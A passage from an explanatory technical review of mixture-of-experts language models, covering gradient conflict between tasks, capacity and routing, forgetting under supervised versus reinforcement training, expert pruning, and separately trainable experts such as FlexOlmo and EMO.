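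Lasy and colleagues argue that such findings are compatible with their own. An expert that often runs on Spanish text helps process Spanish, but Spanish may be a small fraction of all the text it processes. The reading test that Chen and colleagues used to identify exclusive experts could not reveal this because it covers a narrow range of material, with no computer code, for example.

Chen and colleagues also tried to make languages share more experts. In the middle layers, they raised the scores of shared experts in proportion to how strongly each was associated with English. On a set of mathematics problems in six other languages, the average score rose from 80.8 to 82.7 per cent. Swahili gained the most, from 52.8 to 60.0, while German and Japanese did not change. They reported results for the adjustment strength that worked best, so the average gain may be somewhat overstated. Using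 more of the same experts as English appears to have helped for Swahili, at least.

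## Do tasks harm one another in a shared network, and does routing prevent it?

Jacobs and colleagues divided a network in 1991 so that learning one subtask would not disturb another. Today's experts rarely correspond to tasks, so they may not serve this purpose. A model trained on many tasks may do worse on one of them than the same kind of model trained on that task alone, and this loss is the practical measure of interference. It can arise because the tasks require opposite changes to the same weights, or because the network is too small for all the tasks. Separate parameters for each task would solve the first problem, and more parameters the second. A sparse layer adds parameters and may also separate the tasks, so when it helps, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

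### Opposing gradients

Each task has its own loss, and therefore its own gradient on the weights it shares with other tasks. Suppose that tasks A and B share two weights, with gradients g_A = (1, 0.5) and g_B = (−0.8, 0.6). Training moves weights against the gradient, so A needs the first weight to fall and B needs it to rise. Both need the second weight to fall. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, use the standard measure of agreement, the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

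cos = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖) = −0.5 / (1.118 × 1) = −0.45

A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are exactly opposed. Wu and colleagues also measure the conflict rate, which is how often the cosine is negative during training.

Two tasks can both improve even when the cosine between their gradients is negative. If training takes a small step of size η against the sum of the two gradients, A's loss falls by 0.75η and B's by 0.5η. Trained alone, A's loss would have fallen by 1.25η and B's by η, so the tasks slow each other down. But a task can get worse when its gradient is much smaller than the other's. If g_B were a third as long, a step against the new sum would still lower A's loss but would raise B's by about 0.06η.

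Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020 called gradient surgery, which Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, set out and extend. When two gradients have a negative dot product, the program removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

In the example, this gives (1, 0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with g_B is zero, so a small step along it leaves B's loss almost unchanged. The same operation turns g_B into (−0.4, 0.8). The program then adds the two results and steps against their sum, (0.2, 1.6), instead of the sum of the original gradients, (0.2, 1.1).

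With two tasks, surgery always produces a weighted sum of the original gradients, here 1.4 g_A + 1.5 g_B. If g_B were a third as long, the weights would be 1.13 and 2.5, so surgery mainly strengthens the task with the shorter gradient. But a designer can also give a task more weight by hand. This helps to explain why Kurin and colleagues and, separately, Xin and colleagues found in 2022 that simply adding up the task losses does about as well as surgery and similar methods, provided that researchers tune it with equal care. The two approaches are not mathematically equivalent, because surgery can change the weights at every step and a fixed sum cannot. Still, these findings mean that any claimed gain from surgery needs a comparison with a well-tuned sum.

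### Too little room

Wu and colleagues used a tiny network to isolate the effect of size. Each input is four binary digits. The easy tasks are to copy the first or third digit, and the hard tasks are to report whether the first two or last two digits differ. The network has one hidden layer and learns two tasks at a time, one about each half of the input. Wu and colleagues varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 20 and trained every combination 100 times.

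With three hidden units, a network trained on a hard task and an easy one got the hard task right 95 to 96 per cent of the time. When both tasks were hard, accuracy fell to between 86 and 88 per cent. Only the other task had changed, so the drop is due to interference. With four units the gap almost disappeared, at 98 per cent against 99. Four units are in principle enough for both hard tasks, since two can detect whether a pair of digits differs, but only 53 per cent of the runs at that size brought the loss close to zero. With seven or more units, every run did. Spare capacity therefore seems to help training find a solution that a smaller network could also represent.

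The average cosine between the tasks' gradients was most negative at three units, about −0.81, and generally moved closer to zero as the network grew. But it stayed negative even in networks that solved every task. A shortage of room can therefore show up as opposing gradients, but gradients can also oppose each other without lasting harm, perhaps because they are tiny once both tasks are nearly solved. Measuring gradient conflict is not enough by itself to identify which cause is at work.

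The pattern also appears in real language models. Wu and colleagues trained BERT, an older model, through low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices added to a network's existing weights and whose size is set by their rank. They paired questions from two tasks at random and scored each pair +1 if the model got both right or both wrong, and −1 if it got only one right. If a task's partner made no difference, the average score for two hard tasks could be predicted from how each did when paired with an easier task. For commonsense questions and mathematical problems, the predicted average at rank 2 was 0.62, but the observed average was 0.37. At rank 8 the prediction was 0.97 and the observed average 0.94, and at rank 64 both were 0.99. When the tasks were versions of one paraphrase test in four languages, the observed average barely fell short of the prediction at any rank.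 Dissimilar tasks interfered with each other because the adapter's capacity was limited, and the interference ended when the adapter was large enough.

### What routing can separate

Adding experts gives a network more capacity, so it should help with a shortage of capacity however the router assigns tokens. Whether it also reduces gradient conflict depends on the routing. If two tasks use entirely different experts, each expert weight has a zero prediction gradient from at least one of them, so the expert weights add nothing to the dot product of the two tasks' gradients. Routing would then prevent conflict in the expert weights by separating the tasks, whereas gradient surgery removes conflict by projection.

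But this protection covers only the routed experts. Every token uses the same attention weights, router and shared experts. In Kimi K3, more than half of the active parameters lie outside the routed experts. Tokens from different tasks will also often go to the same routed expert, because routers tend to assign tokens more by word and language than by subject.

Gan and Lei (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity*, argue that load balancing makes this worse, because a router that must keep all experts equally busy will send unrelated tokens through the same expert, where their gradients interfere. They propose giving the experts a shared pool of weights and cutting an expert's connection to parts of the pool where its gradients oppose another expert's. Their argument seems to conflict with Lasy and colleagues' view that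 unrelated features can share an expert with little confusion. Both could be partly right, because Lasy and colleagues consider confusion while an expert processes a token, and Gan and Lei consider how training changes the expert's weights from one token to the next.

### Twelve translation tasks in one model

The best-known evidence that sparse layers reduce interference comes from Shazeer and colleagues' paper of 2017. A year earlier, Johnson and colleagues at Google had trained a single copy of the dense GNMT system on twelve language pairs at once. It did worse than twelve separate copies on every pair, by 1.7 BLEU points on average. Shazeer and colleagues did not find this surprising, because twelve models have twelve times the capacity and had twelve times the training in total. They trained one sparse model on the same data, for the same number of examples (about 3 billion sentence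 pairs):

| Translation | Twelve separate dense models | One shared dense model | One shared sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 36.47 | 34.40 | 37.46 |
| German to English | 31.77 | 31.17 | 34.80 |
| Japanese to English | 23.41 | 21.62 | 25.91 |
| Korean to English | 25.42 | 22.87 | 28.71 |
| Portuguese to English | 44.40 | 42.53 | 46.13 |
| Spanish to English | 38.00 | 36.04 | 39.39 |
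| English to French | 35.37 | 34.00 | 36.59 |
| English to German | 26.43 | 23.15 | 24.53 |
| English to Japanese | 23.66 | 21.10 | 22.78 |
| English to Korean | 19.75 | 18.41 | 16.62 |
| English to Portuguese | 38.40 | 37.35 | 37.90 |
| English to Spanish | 34.50 | 34.25 | 36.21 |

The sparse model beat the shared dense model on eleven of the twelve pairs, by up to 5.84 points. Its perplexity was 19 per cent lower, and it used less than half the computation per step. It also beat the separate models on eight pairs, so a single model for all twelve tasks did not have to be worse than a specialist for each.

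The experiment cannot show that routing was the reason. The sparse model had 8.7 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as the shared dense model's 278 million. Even the twelve separate models had only 3.3 billion combined. If the shared dense model failed mainly because it had too few parameters, any design with so many more might have recovered the loss, whether or not it kept the languages apart. A dense model with 8.7 billion parameters would have been the natural comparison, but it would have been far too expensive to train in 2017.

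The sparse model's gains over the shared dense model were also uneven, averaging 4.0 points when translating into English and 1.1 when translating out of it. It did worse than the separate models on four language pairs, all of which start from English. One plausible reason is that the parts of the model that produce English are trained on six tasks, while those that produce Korean or German are trained on one task each. This would be the shortage of examples that Jordan and Jacobs had warned of.

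Shazeer and colleagues give a related explanation for English to Korean, the only pair on which the sparse model did worse than the shared dense one. The rarer language pairs had few real examples, and the training data repeated them many times. The model overtrained on them, learning those sentences too closely and translating new ones less well. A large number of parameters makes this easier, so more capacity can remove the competition between tasks but cause overtraining on the tasks with the least data.

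Later translation systems had the same problem. Meta's NLLB-200, released in 2022, translates between about 200 languages, and its largest version is a mixture of experts with 54.5 billion parameters. Its developers found that sparse models overfit the languages with the least data, so they randomly blanked out expert outputs during training and introduced the language pairs most prone to overfitting later. Such a model differs from a dense one that does equal computation in both its number of parameters and its routing, so comparing the two again doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

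Keeping languages apart isn't always desirable. When Chen and colleagues made languages share more experts, Swahili gained the most, which suggests that the benefits of shared parameters outweigh the harms for a language with little text of its own.

In the hash-routing experiments of Roller and colleagues, a fixed table did about as well as a learned router, which further suggests that much of the gain comes from size. Such a table would partly separate languages, because they use different words, but it cannot separate two tasks written in the same English vocabulary.

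### Specialists against generalists

Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MoEMB*, tried to find out which cause matters more. Their models turn a text, picture, video or document into a list of numbers called an embedding. The models are trained to give a query and its correct match similar embeddings, so that a search engine can find the match by comparing them. One model has to serve many tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph or finding the picture that fits a caption.

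Cui and colleagues fine-tuned three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, two dense and one sparse. For each they trained one specialist on image classification, another on image retrieval, and a generalist on the full mixture of tasks, with the same settings throughout:

| Model | Classification, specialist | Classification, generalist | Retrieval, specialist | Retrieval, generalist | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
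| Dense, 2 billion | 60.69 | 56.53 | 73.06 | 71.17 | 3.02 |
| Dense, 9 billion | 63.50 | 61.34 | 77.49 | 75.81 | 1.92 |
| Sparse, 35 billion (3.1 billion active) | 59.73 | 58.97 | 74.04 | 72.54 | 1.13 |

Generalists fell less far behind specialists as the total number of parameters grew. The gap was smaller for the sparse model than for the dense 9-billion-parameter one, although the sparse model used about a third as many parameters on each token. The sparse specialists were on average no better (66.89 against 66.88) than those of the smallest model, which had 2 billion parameters, but the sparse generalist beat the 2-billion-parameter generalist by 1.9 points. The additional experts therefore helped only when the model had many groups of tasks, as one would expect if tasks had been competing for capacity.

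Three models are too few to establish a trend, however, especially since each had its own pretraining. Most of the sparse model's advantage over the 9-billion-parameter model comes from classification; in retrieval their losses were nearly the same, at 1.50 and 1.68 points. Although the sparse generalist lost less, the dense 9-billion-parameter generalist still scored higher on both groups of tasks.

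Cui and colleagues tested the rival explanation by measuring gradient conflict between ten categories of task. Their score is the absolute value of the cosine when the cosine is negative and zero otherwise, so A and B in the earlier example would score 0.45. The average score was 0.020 and the highest was 0.112. They conclude that generalists lose performance mainly because they lack capacity, not because the tasks conflict.

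The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns the model's output embeddings and not the weights that the tasks share. Gradients that agree on the output can still conflict on the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight w and an output of w × x, and tasks A and B, with inputs of 1 and −1, both need a higher output. Their gradients on the output are identical, but increasing the output requires raising w for A and lowering it for B. Cui and colleagues also measured conflict on one set of shared weights, those of the router, and found even less there (0.003 on average). But the router is a very small part of the network, and the attention and expert weights, where most of the learning happens, could behave differently. The model they measured was also sparse, since it had a router. Gradients might conflict more in the dense models, where the losses to be explained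 were larger.

The same paper's routing data provide a better argument for capacity. Cui and colleagues compared how ten categories of task spread their tokens over the 256 experts in each layer. With the same type of input, two different tasks used the experts almost as similarly as two samples of a single task. Changing the type of input, for instance from photographs to document pages, made about three times as much difference. Because the router hardly separated tasks with the same type of input, sending image tasks to different experts was probably not what reduced interference between them, if the sparse model did reduce it.

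Extra capacity is useful only with enough training. Cui and colleagues also made the dense 2-billion-parameter model sparse by copying its feed-forward networks into several experts and adding a new router. With four experts, one of them active, the model scored 62.44 on a benchmark of 78 tasks, against 62.41 for the dense model. With 32 experts, the score fell to 60.26, even though the model had many more parameters in total. Cui and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning offered too little data to train a good router. The successful sparse model had learned its experts and router during pretraining, on far more text and images.

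### Telling the router which task it has

If a router doesn't separate tasks on its own, a designer can penalise it for sending conflicting tasks to the same experts. Another option is task-level routing, in which the choice of experts depends on a label for the task and not only on the token. Jacobs and Jordan's "what" and "where" system worked this way. Cui and colleagues tried both in their sparse model.

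Their conflict-aware loss compares the gradients that two tasks produce on the router. When the gradients oppose each other, the loss rewards the router for spreading the two tasks over different experts, in proportion to the conflict. For task-level routing they added a learned set of numbers to the router's scores, which shifts all of a task's tokens towards certain experts. In one version these numbers came from the task's label, and in another from the wording of the instruction. Scores are averages over the 78 tasks:

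| Where the model reads out the embedding | Router | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the input | Trained | 69.50 |
| Last token of the input | Trained with the conflict-aware loss | 69.80 |
| Last token of the input | Trained with load-balancing loss and z-loss | 66.62 |
| Special added token | Trained | 70.34 |
| Special added token | Trained, with task label | 69.55 |
| Special added token | Trained, with instruction | 69.55 |
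| Special added token | Frozen after pretraining | 70.38 |

Only the rows that read out the embedding in the same way are comparable, so the frozen router's top score does not by itself show that freezing helps. Among comparable rows, freezing the router made almost no difference (70.38 against 70.34), and the conflict-aware loss gained 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Task labels and instructions each lowered the score by about 0.8 points. This was a weak test of the conflict-aware loss, because the loss's strength depends on the conflict in the router's gradients, and there was almost none.

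The balancing losses had the clearest effect, a drop of 2.9 points. This is consistent with Gan and Lei's claim that forced balance mixes tokens that do not belong together. But the router had already learned a division of labour in pretraining, and any loss that pushed it away from that division might have hurt performance.

Cui and colleagues also tested a fixed rule, with one expert for each type of input. A model built this way from the dense 2-billion-parameter model scored 64.2, up from 63.6, with the same computation per token. The sparse model with a learned router scored 70.4, but it started from a different and much larger pretrained network, so the gap does not isolate the effect of learned routing. They object to fixed rules because the number of experts can grow only if the designer adds categories, whereas a learned router can use as many experts as the hardware can hold.

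A task label also has to be available when people use the model, and ordinary chatbot requests don't include one. Gan and Lei point out that a router trained with labels may come to depend on them and ignore the content. They withhold the label at random, at rates rising from 50 to 90 per cent, so that the router learns to choose experts from the input alone. Even a perfect label would help only as far as the tasks need to be separated.

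### When skills arrive one after another

In pretraining, a model sees all kinds of text mixed together. After that, companies train it further on particular skills, often in stages, and there interference can be much more severe. The best evidence so far comes from dense models. Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach mathematics and general conversation to Qwen-2.5-7B. A program rewarded correct answers in mathematics, while another model graded the conversations:

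| Training | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Conversation only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then conversation | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Conversation, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Both mixed, with surgery in each module | 60.0 | 50.6 |

When mathematics came second, the model forgot part of what it had learned about conversation, and its score dropped from 47.9 to 41.0. In the reverse order, it learned conversation less well than if it had started with conversation, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity. Training on mathematics makes the model's word choices more predictable, while training on conversation makes them more varied. A model that has become predictable tries fewer different answers, so reinforcement learning has fewer to choose from. The harm comes from the state in which the earlier stage left the network,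 not from a clash between simultaneous gradients or a shortage of parameters.

With a third skill, following precise instructions, the order mattered far more. A model trained on conversation, then mathematics, then instructions scored 59.9 in mathematics, but swapping the first two stages reduced the score to 0.9. The model trained on mathematics first may have kept some mathematical ability but stopped giving answers in a form that the test accepts. It could still answer many questions on general knowledge and logic, where it scored 35.3, compared with 30.4 for the other model.

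Mixing the tasks' data avoids having to choose an order for them, but their gradients can then conflict. Cai and colleagues found frequent conflict between mathematics and conversation in Llama-3.1-8B, and conflict in Qwen that varied widely across the network. They therefore apply gradient surgery separately to each module, such as the attention or the feed-forward network of a single layer. If surgery instead treats all the network's weights as one long list, a conflict in one module can alter the update everywhere, or agreement elsewhere can hide it. Projecting the gradients took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour training run, though the program has to store a separate gradient for each task.

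Modular surgery beat plain mixing on average across eleven tests, by 4.5 points with Qwen and 4.3 with Llama. Two-thirds of the Qwen gain comes from one conversation test, where plain mixing scored 26.2 and surgery 59.3. When Cai and colleagues added instruction-following as a third task, the advantage on Llama grew to 5.3 points, but on Qwen it shrank to 0.4 (45.0 against 44.6), and surgery on the whole network did worse than plain mixing. The Qwen result is what Kurin, Xin and their colleagues would have predicted. Cai and colleagues also tried other proportions of the two kinds of data, and even with 90 per cent mathematics the mixed model did not match the one trained on mathematics alone. But changing the proportions is only one way to tune plain mixing, so their results don't settle the dispute.

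### Imitation and reinforcement

The training method also affects how much tasks disturb each other. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers from another source, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared the two on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming. They started from a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

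| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Supervised training in stages made the model worse at all four subjects. The same method on mixed data improved all four, so the stages caused the damage. Reinforcement learning worked with both arrangements, but better in stages. Supervised training on science alone raised the science score by 8.6 points but cut the logic score from 31 to 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning on science alone raised the science score by 13.6 points and left the logic score unchanged.

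Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to how far and in which directions the weights move. The total change, measured as the length of the vector of weight changes, was about 7.4 with supervised training and 0.03 with reinforcement learning. The changes from reinforcement learning were practically unrelated between subjects, with cosines of around 0.00001. Those from supervised training overlapped heavily, with cosines from about 0.1 to nearly 1 in absolute value. A positive cosine means that training on two subjects moves the weights in similar directions, which isn't a conflict, but for some pairs, such as mathematics and programming, the directions were opposite.

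Their theoretical explanation is that the positive and negative weights GRPO gives the answers to one question add up to zero, so whatever the answers' gradients have in common cancels. Suppose the model writes one right answer and one wrong answer, and the gradients that would make them more probable are (5.1, 2.0) and (4.9, 2.0). With weights of +1 and −1, the average is (0.1, 0). Supervised training on the right answer would use all of (5.1, 2.0), including the large part unrelated to why the answer is right.

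From this, Zhu and colleagues derive limits on the average dot product I between the gradients of tasks A and B:

|I_supervised| ≤ M_A M_B and |I_reinforcement| ≤ V_A V_B

M is the typical size of a task's gradient on the example answers, and V is the typical variation among the gradients of the model's own answers to one question. The measured values were about 7.1 for M in supervised training and about 0.01 for V in reinforcement learning.

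These are ceilings, not predictions, and a method that takes very small steps would have a low ceiling even if every step did harm. But smaller steps can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also improved the target subject more. The gradient cosines, which don't depend on step size, were lower too, at about 0.001 against 0.1. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model and got the same pattern.

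The claim that skills coexist under reinforcement learning conflicts with the forgetting that Cai and colleagues observed under very similar algorithms. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues' four subjects all have answers that a program can check and all reward careful reasoning, so a model that improves at one may well improve at the others. Mathematics and open conversation, however, reward different behaviour and push the variety of the model's word choices in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning may keep updates small, but even small updates can interfere with one another when tasks reward different behaviour.

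Neither study used a sparse model, so it remains untested whether routing would have prevented the forgetting. DeepSeek-V4's developers built their final model from separately trained specialists rather than relying on routing to prevent forgetting.

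## Can the parts be trained, added and removed separately?

The experts in an ordinary mixture of experts mostly don't work as separate modules, because joint training adapts each one to the others and to the layers that all tokens share. If they did, a company could train a new expert without changing the rest, delete one it no longer wanted, or load only the few that a task needed. Several research groups have therefore changed the training to make the experts easier to separate.

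### Why an expert does not work alone

An expert's output is one term in a weighted sum, and training corrects the sum. In the earlier example, the first two of four experts output 3 and 5, and the layer outputs 3.54. If an engineer deletes the second expert, the third takes its place with a gate value of 0.13. If the third expert outputs 1, the layer's output drops to 2.74, although the later layers learned to work with 3.54. The first expert still outputs 3, but training adjusted that output only in combination with the second expert's.

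A task uses far more experts than a single token does, because routers tend to group tokens by word rather than by subject. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) describes how an ordinary mixture spreads the words of a health article across many groups of experts. There is therefore no small set of medical experts that a hospital could load without the rest.

### Removing experts from a finished model

Deleting experts from a trained model is called expert pruning. It saves memory but hardly any time per request, as *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) points out, because the router still picks the same number of experts for each token.

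Engineers first have to decide which experts to delete. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, run a sample of text through the model and give each expert a score:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens x that reach expert j

The REAP method deletes the lowest-scoring experts in every layer. An expert scores highly if the router gives it a large weight and its output is large. The score is an average over only the tokens the expert processes, so a rarely used expert can still score well.

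The alternative is to merge similar experts into one, which earlier studies had favoured on the basis of perplexity and multiple-choice tests. Lasby and colleagues show that merging prevents the router from varying the mixture of the merged experts. Suppose that two experts always output 3 and 5, and that the router weights them 0.73 and 0.27 on one token and the other way round on the next. The layer outputs 3.54 and then 4.46. If the two are merged by averaging, the new expert outputs 4 both times. This assumes that averaging two experts' weights averages their outputs, which is only roughly true. After pruning, the router still controls each surviving expert separately, and errors arise only on tokens that would have used a deleted one. Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 and lost at most 2 per cent in accuracy on code generation.

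Redundancy explains better than separability why a model can lose half its experts with so little damage. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found that GPT-OSS models could also lose about half their experts before scores fell below those of the full model, and that the pattern was much the same in every subject. If the experts had been specialised by subject, pruning would have lowered scores sharply in some subjects and not in others. However, the sample text was general, which according to the paper favours general experts over specialists.

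Deleting experts can harm a model's performance in one language much more than in another. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, applied REAP to four models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. When they used English text to choose which quarter of the experts to delete, scores fell by a median of 1.7 points on an English reading test and 21.4 points on the same questions in Lithuanian. In one case, Qwen3-30B-A3B still answered 93.3 per cent of the English questions correctly, but its Lithuanian score dropped from 89.9 to 22.3 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

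Very few experts were responsible for the loss. REAP kept 90 to 94 per cent of the same experts whether it used English or Lithuanian sample texts. But in the last layers, eight experts receive 55 to 72 per cent of the selections for Lithuanian text, compared with 19 to 39 per cent for English, and pruning on English text removes some of those eight. Using Lithuanian text to choose which experts to keep removed most of the loss, and English comprehension was on average 2.5 points better than after pruning on English text. Rasymas and Kvedaras also cite a finding that removing three particular experts out of 6,144 can break Qwen3-30B-A3B. So a model may depend on a few experts even if it can lose hundreds of others, and a test in one language will not show which ones it needs.

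Removing whole experts may not be the best way to prune a model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removes individual hidden units from all the experts instead. With a quarter of the units removed, six models kept between 91 and 98 per cent of their performance. With half removed, however, Qwen3 kept only 61 per cent, compared with 77 per cent under REAP.

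The most direct test of separability is to keep only the experts that the model uses most on one subject, then test it on that subject. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) did this with an ordinary mixture of 128 experts per layer, using sample questions to choose which quarter of the experts to keep for each subject. Scores fell by more than 10 points, to below those of a dense model with the same number of active parameters. A more elaborate selection method helped when many experts were kept, but not when few were.

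### Does training find the right division?

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tested whether a modular network would discover a clean division in data that had one. They generated artificial data from several known rules, so that the ideal division was one module per rule. They compared a single network, modular networks that had to learn which module to use, and a modular network whose routing was set by the rule behind each example.

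The network with the right division did best, and its advantage was larger when there were many rules. The networks that learned their own routing got only part of this benefit. Some left modules idle, and others mixed several rules in one module. The tasks were much simpler than language, but the experiment tested separately whether a good division helps and whether ordinary training finds one, two questions that tend to be hard to separate in language models. A good division did help, but ordinary training did not reliably find it. The remaining options are to impose a division or to change the training so that a good one is easier to find.

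### Branches with a joint finish

DEMix, published in 2021, gave each labelled domain, such as news or medical papers, its own expert in every layer, and used the label instead of a learned router to choose the expert. Engineers could add an expert for a new domain or remove an existing one, but the method required a domain label or an estimate of the domain for each text.

Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), from 2024, trains the experts separately and learns the routing afterwards. It starts with several copies of one dense model and trains each copy on a different domain. It then combines the copies into a mixture, using their feed-forward networks as the experts and averaging all the other weights, including those for attention. Finally, it trains the whole mixture, with a new router, on the combined data. This corrects the mismatch between the separately trained parts, but it requires all the data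 to be in one place, which rules out a hospital or publisher that cannot share its texts.

### FlexOlmo

Ai2's *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes the final stage of joint training. It starts with a dense model of 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner receives a copy and turns it into a small mixture with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's feed-forward network. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, then trains only the other expert and that expert's part of the router on private text.

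Each new expert learns to work with the frozen expert and with attention layers that never change. Two owners who have never exchanged anything therefore produce experts that work with the same fixed components. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the frozen one, the combined model's average score was 38.8, compared with 44.4 for the simplest version that included it.

The router must also be built without joint training. Each expert has its own row of weights in the router matrix, so each owner can supply one row. A separate model converts some of the owner's documents into lists of numbers, and their average becomes the row's starting value, so the row already points towards that kind of text. Training then adjusts the row against the public expert's row, which stays fixed. Stacking the rows produces the router.

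This leaves a gap, because the maths expert has only ever competed with the public expert and never with the news expert. Shi and colleagues add a negative number bᵢ to each private expert's score, so that an expert runs only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

where rᵢ is its row and r_pub the public one. An expert then has to beat the public one by a margin, which makes it less likely to push in on tokens that belong elsewhere. If the owners are willing, a short final round can also tune the router on public documents that resemble their private ones.

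The main comparison used the public model and three private sets (maths, code and educational texts). The average covers 24 tasks in eight groups:

| Model | Average | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Maths model alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code model alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Weighted average of all weights | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Weighted average of all predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
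| BTX, finished on public data only | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo beat every other method of combining separately trained models, though BTX was at a disadvantage because its last step normally uses everyone's data. Joint training on the same data scored 3.7 points higher but used twice the computation. At equal computation FlexOlmo was slightly ahead, but the difference may not mean much because each task had only 100 questions. Training separately hurt performance on code most. The combined model did worse on code than the code model alone, and almost 10 points worse than the better of the two jointly trained models.

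The full version has 37 billion parameters and eight experts per layer. It runs four experts per token, so 20 billion parameters are active. Shi and colleagues used the mixture to join parts, and the model largely lacks the saving in computation that motivates most sparse models.

An engineer can switch an expert off by deleting it and its row in the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news while its other scores hardly changed. Deletion also guarantees that the news data no longer influences the model, because no other expert trained on it. Pruning an ordinary mixture could not guarantee this. The guarantee is a little weaker if the owners tuned the router, since each owner's private texts influenced the choice of public documents for that step. Deletion does not remove the ability to write news, which the model can still do as well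 as the public model.

Owners who share an expert also share any training data it has memorised. Shi and colleagues prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths set, and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6 per cent for a dense model trained on the maths documents, 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo, and 0.1 per cent for the public model, which was not trained on them. For sensitive records, they recommend training methods that formally limit what a model can reveal about any one document.

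### Smaller experts and looser coordination

Each FlexOlmo expert has as many feed-forward weights as a complete 7-billion-parameter model, so the design becomes unwieldy once many owners join. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the experts with low-rank adapters. To make an adapter, it subtracts the public expert's weights from a private expert's weights and keeps only the strongest components of the difference, whose number is the adapter's rank. With well-chosen ranks, the average score rose from 45.46 with full-size experts to 47.18, while the total size fell from 33.27 to 10.75 billion parameters. Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks using the same groups of tests on which they report the result, so the gain is probably overstated, but a threefold reduction in size would be useful even if the scores were only equal. Tests of reasoning needed higher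 ranks than tests of knowledge.

FlexMoRE came out of Danish Foundation Models, a project meant to let hospitals, universities and public bodies contribute to Danish-language models without handing over their data. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the eventual aim is for users to download only the languages and subjects they need.

Other successors train the experts in less isolation. *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that experts trained only on private data become hard to coordinate, because the router's later training never includes that data. It therefore adds public documents that resemble the private data to both each expert's training and the router's. *DistMoE* (2026) applies a similar two-expert scheme to models that read images, and calibrates the routing during separate training so that the router needs no further training on the combined data.

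### Groups that form without labels

All these designs need somebody to name the domains in advance. EMO, by Wang, Bhagia and Min, relies on a weaker hint, that tokens in the same document usually belong to the same subject. During training, the program averages the router's probabilities over a whole document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as that document's pool. The router must select each token's eight experts from this pool. The pool's size varies at random from 8 to all 127 routed experts, so that the model learns to work with subsets of any size.

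A balancing loss calculated over only a few documents would work against this, so Wang and colleagues calculate it over the global batch, as Qiu and colleagues proposed.

EMO and an ordinary mixture each had 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and were trained on the same trillion tokens. Keeping only the quarter of EMO's experts most relevant to a subject lowered its scores by about 1 point, and keeping only an eighth lowered them by about 3. The same cuts lowered the ordinary mixture's scores by about 10 and 15 points. A single worked example from a subject was enough to pick the right experts. The groups that formed in EMO had recognisable themes, such as health or US politics, while the ordinary mixture had groups for prepositions and proper names.

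Making the experts separable slightly lowered most scores. With all its experts, EMO was 0.8 to 1.9 points behind the ordinary mixture on four of five sets of tests and slightly ahead on the fifth. Still, EMO shows that the entanglement of ordinary experts comes from their training and is not inherent in the architecture.

Training a part separately and putting it back works less well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts by itself and returned it to the full model. The full model improved, but it still performed worse than the group on its own.

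### Adding up weight changes

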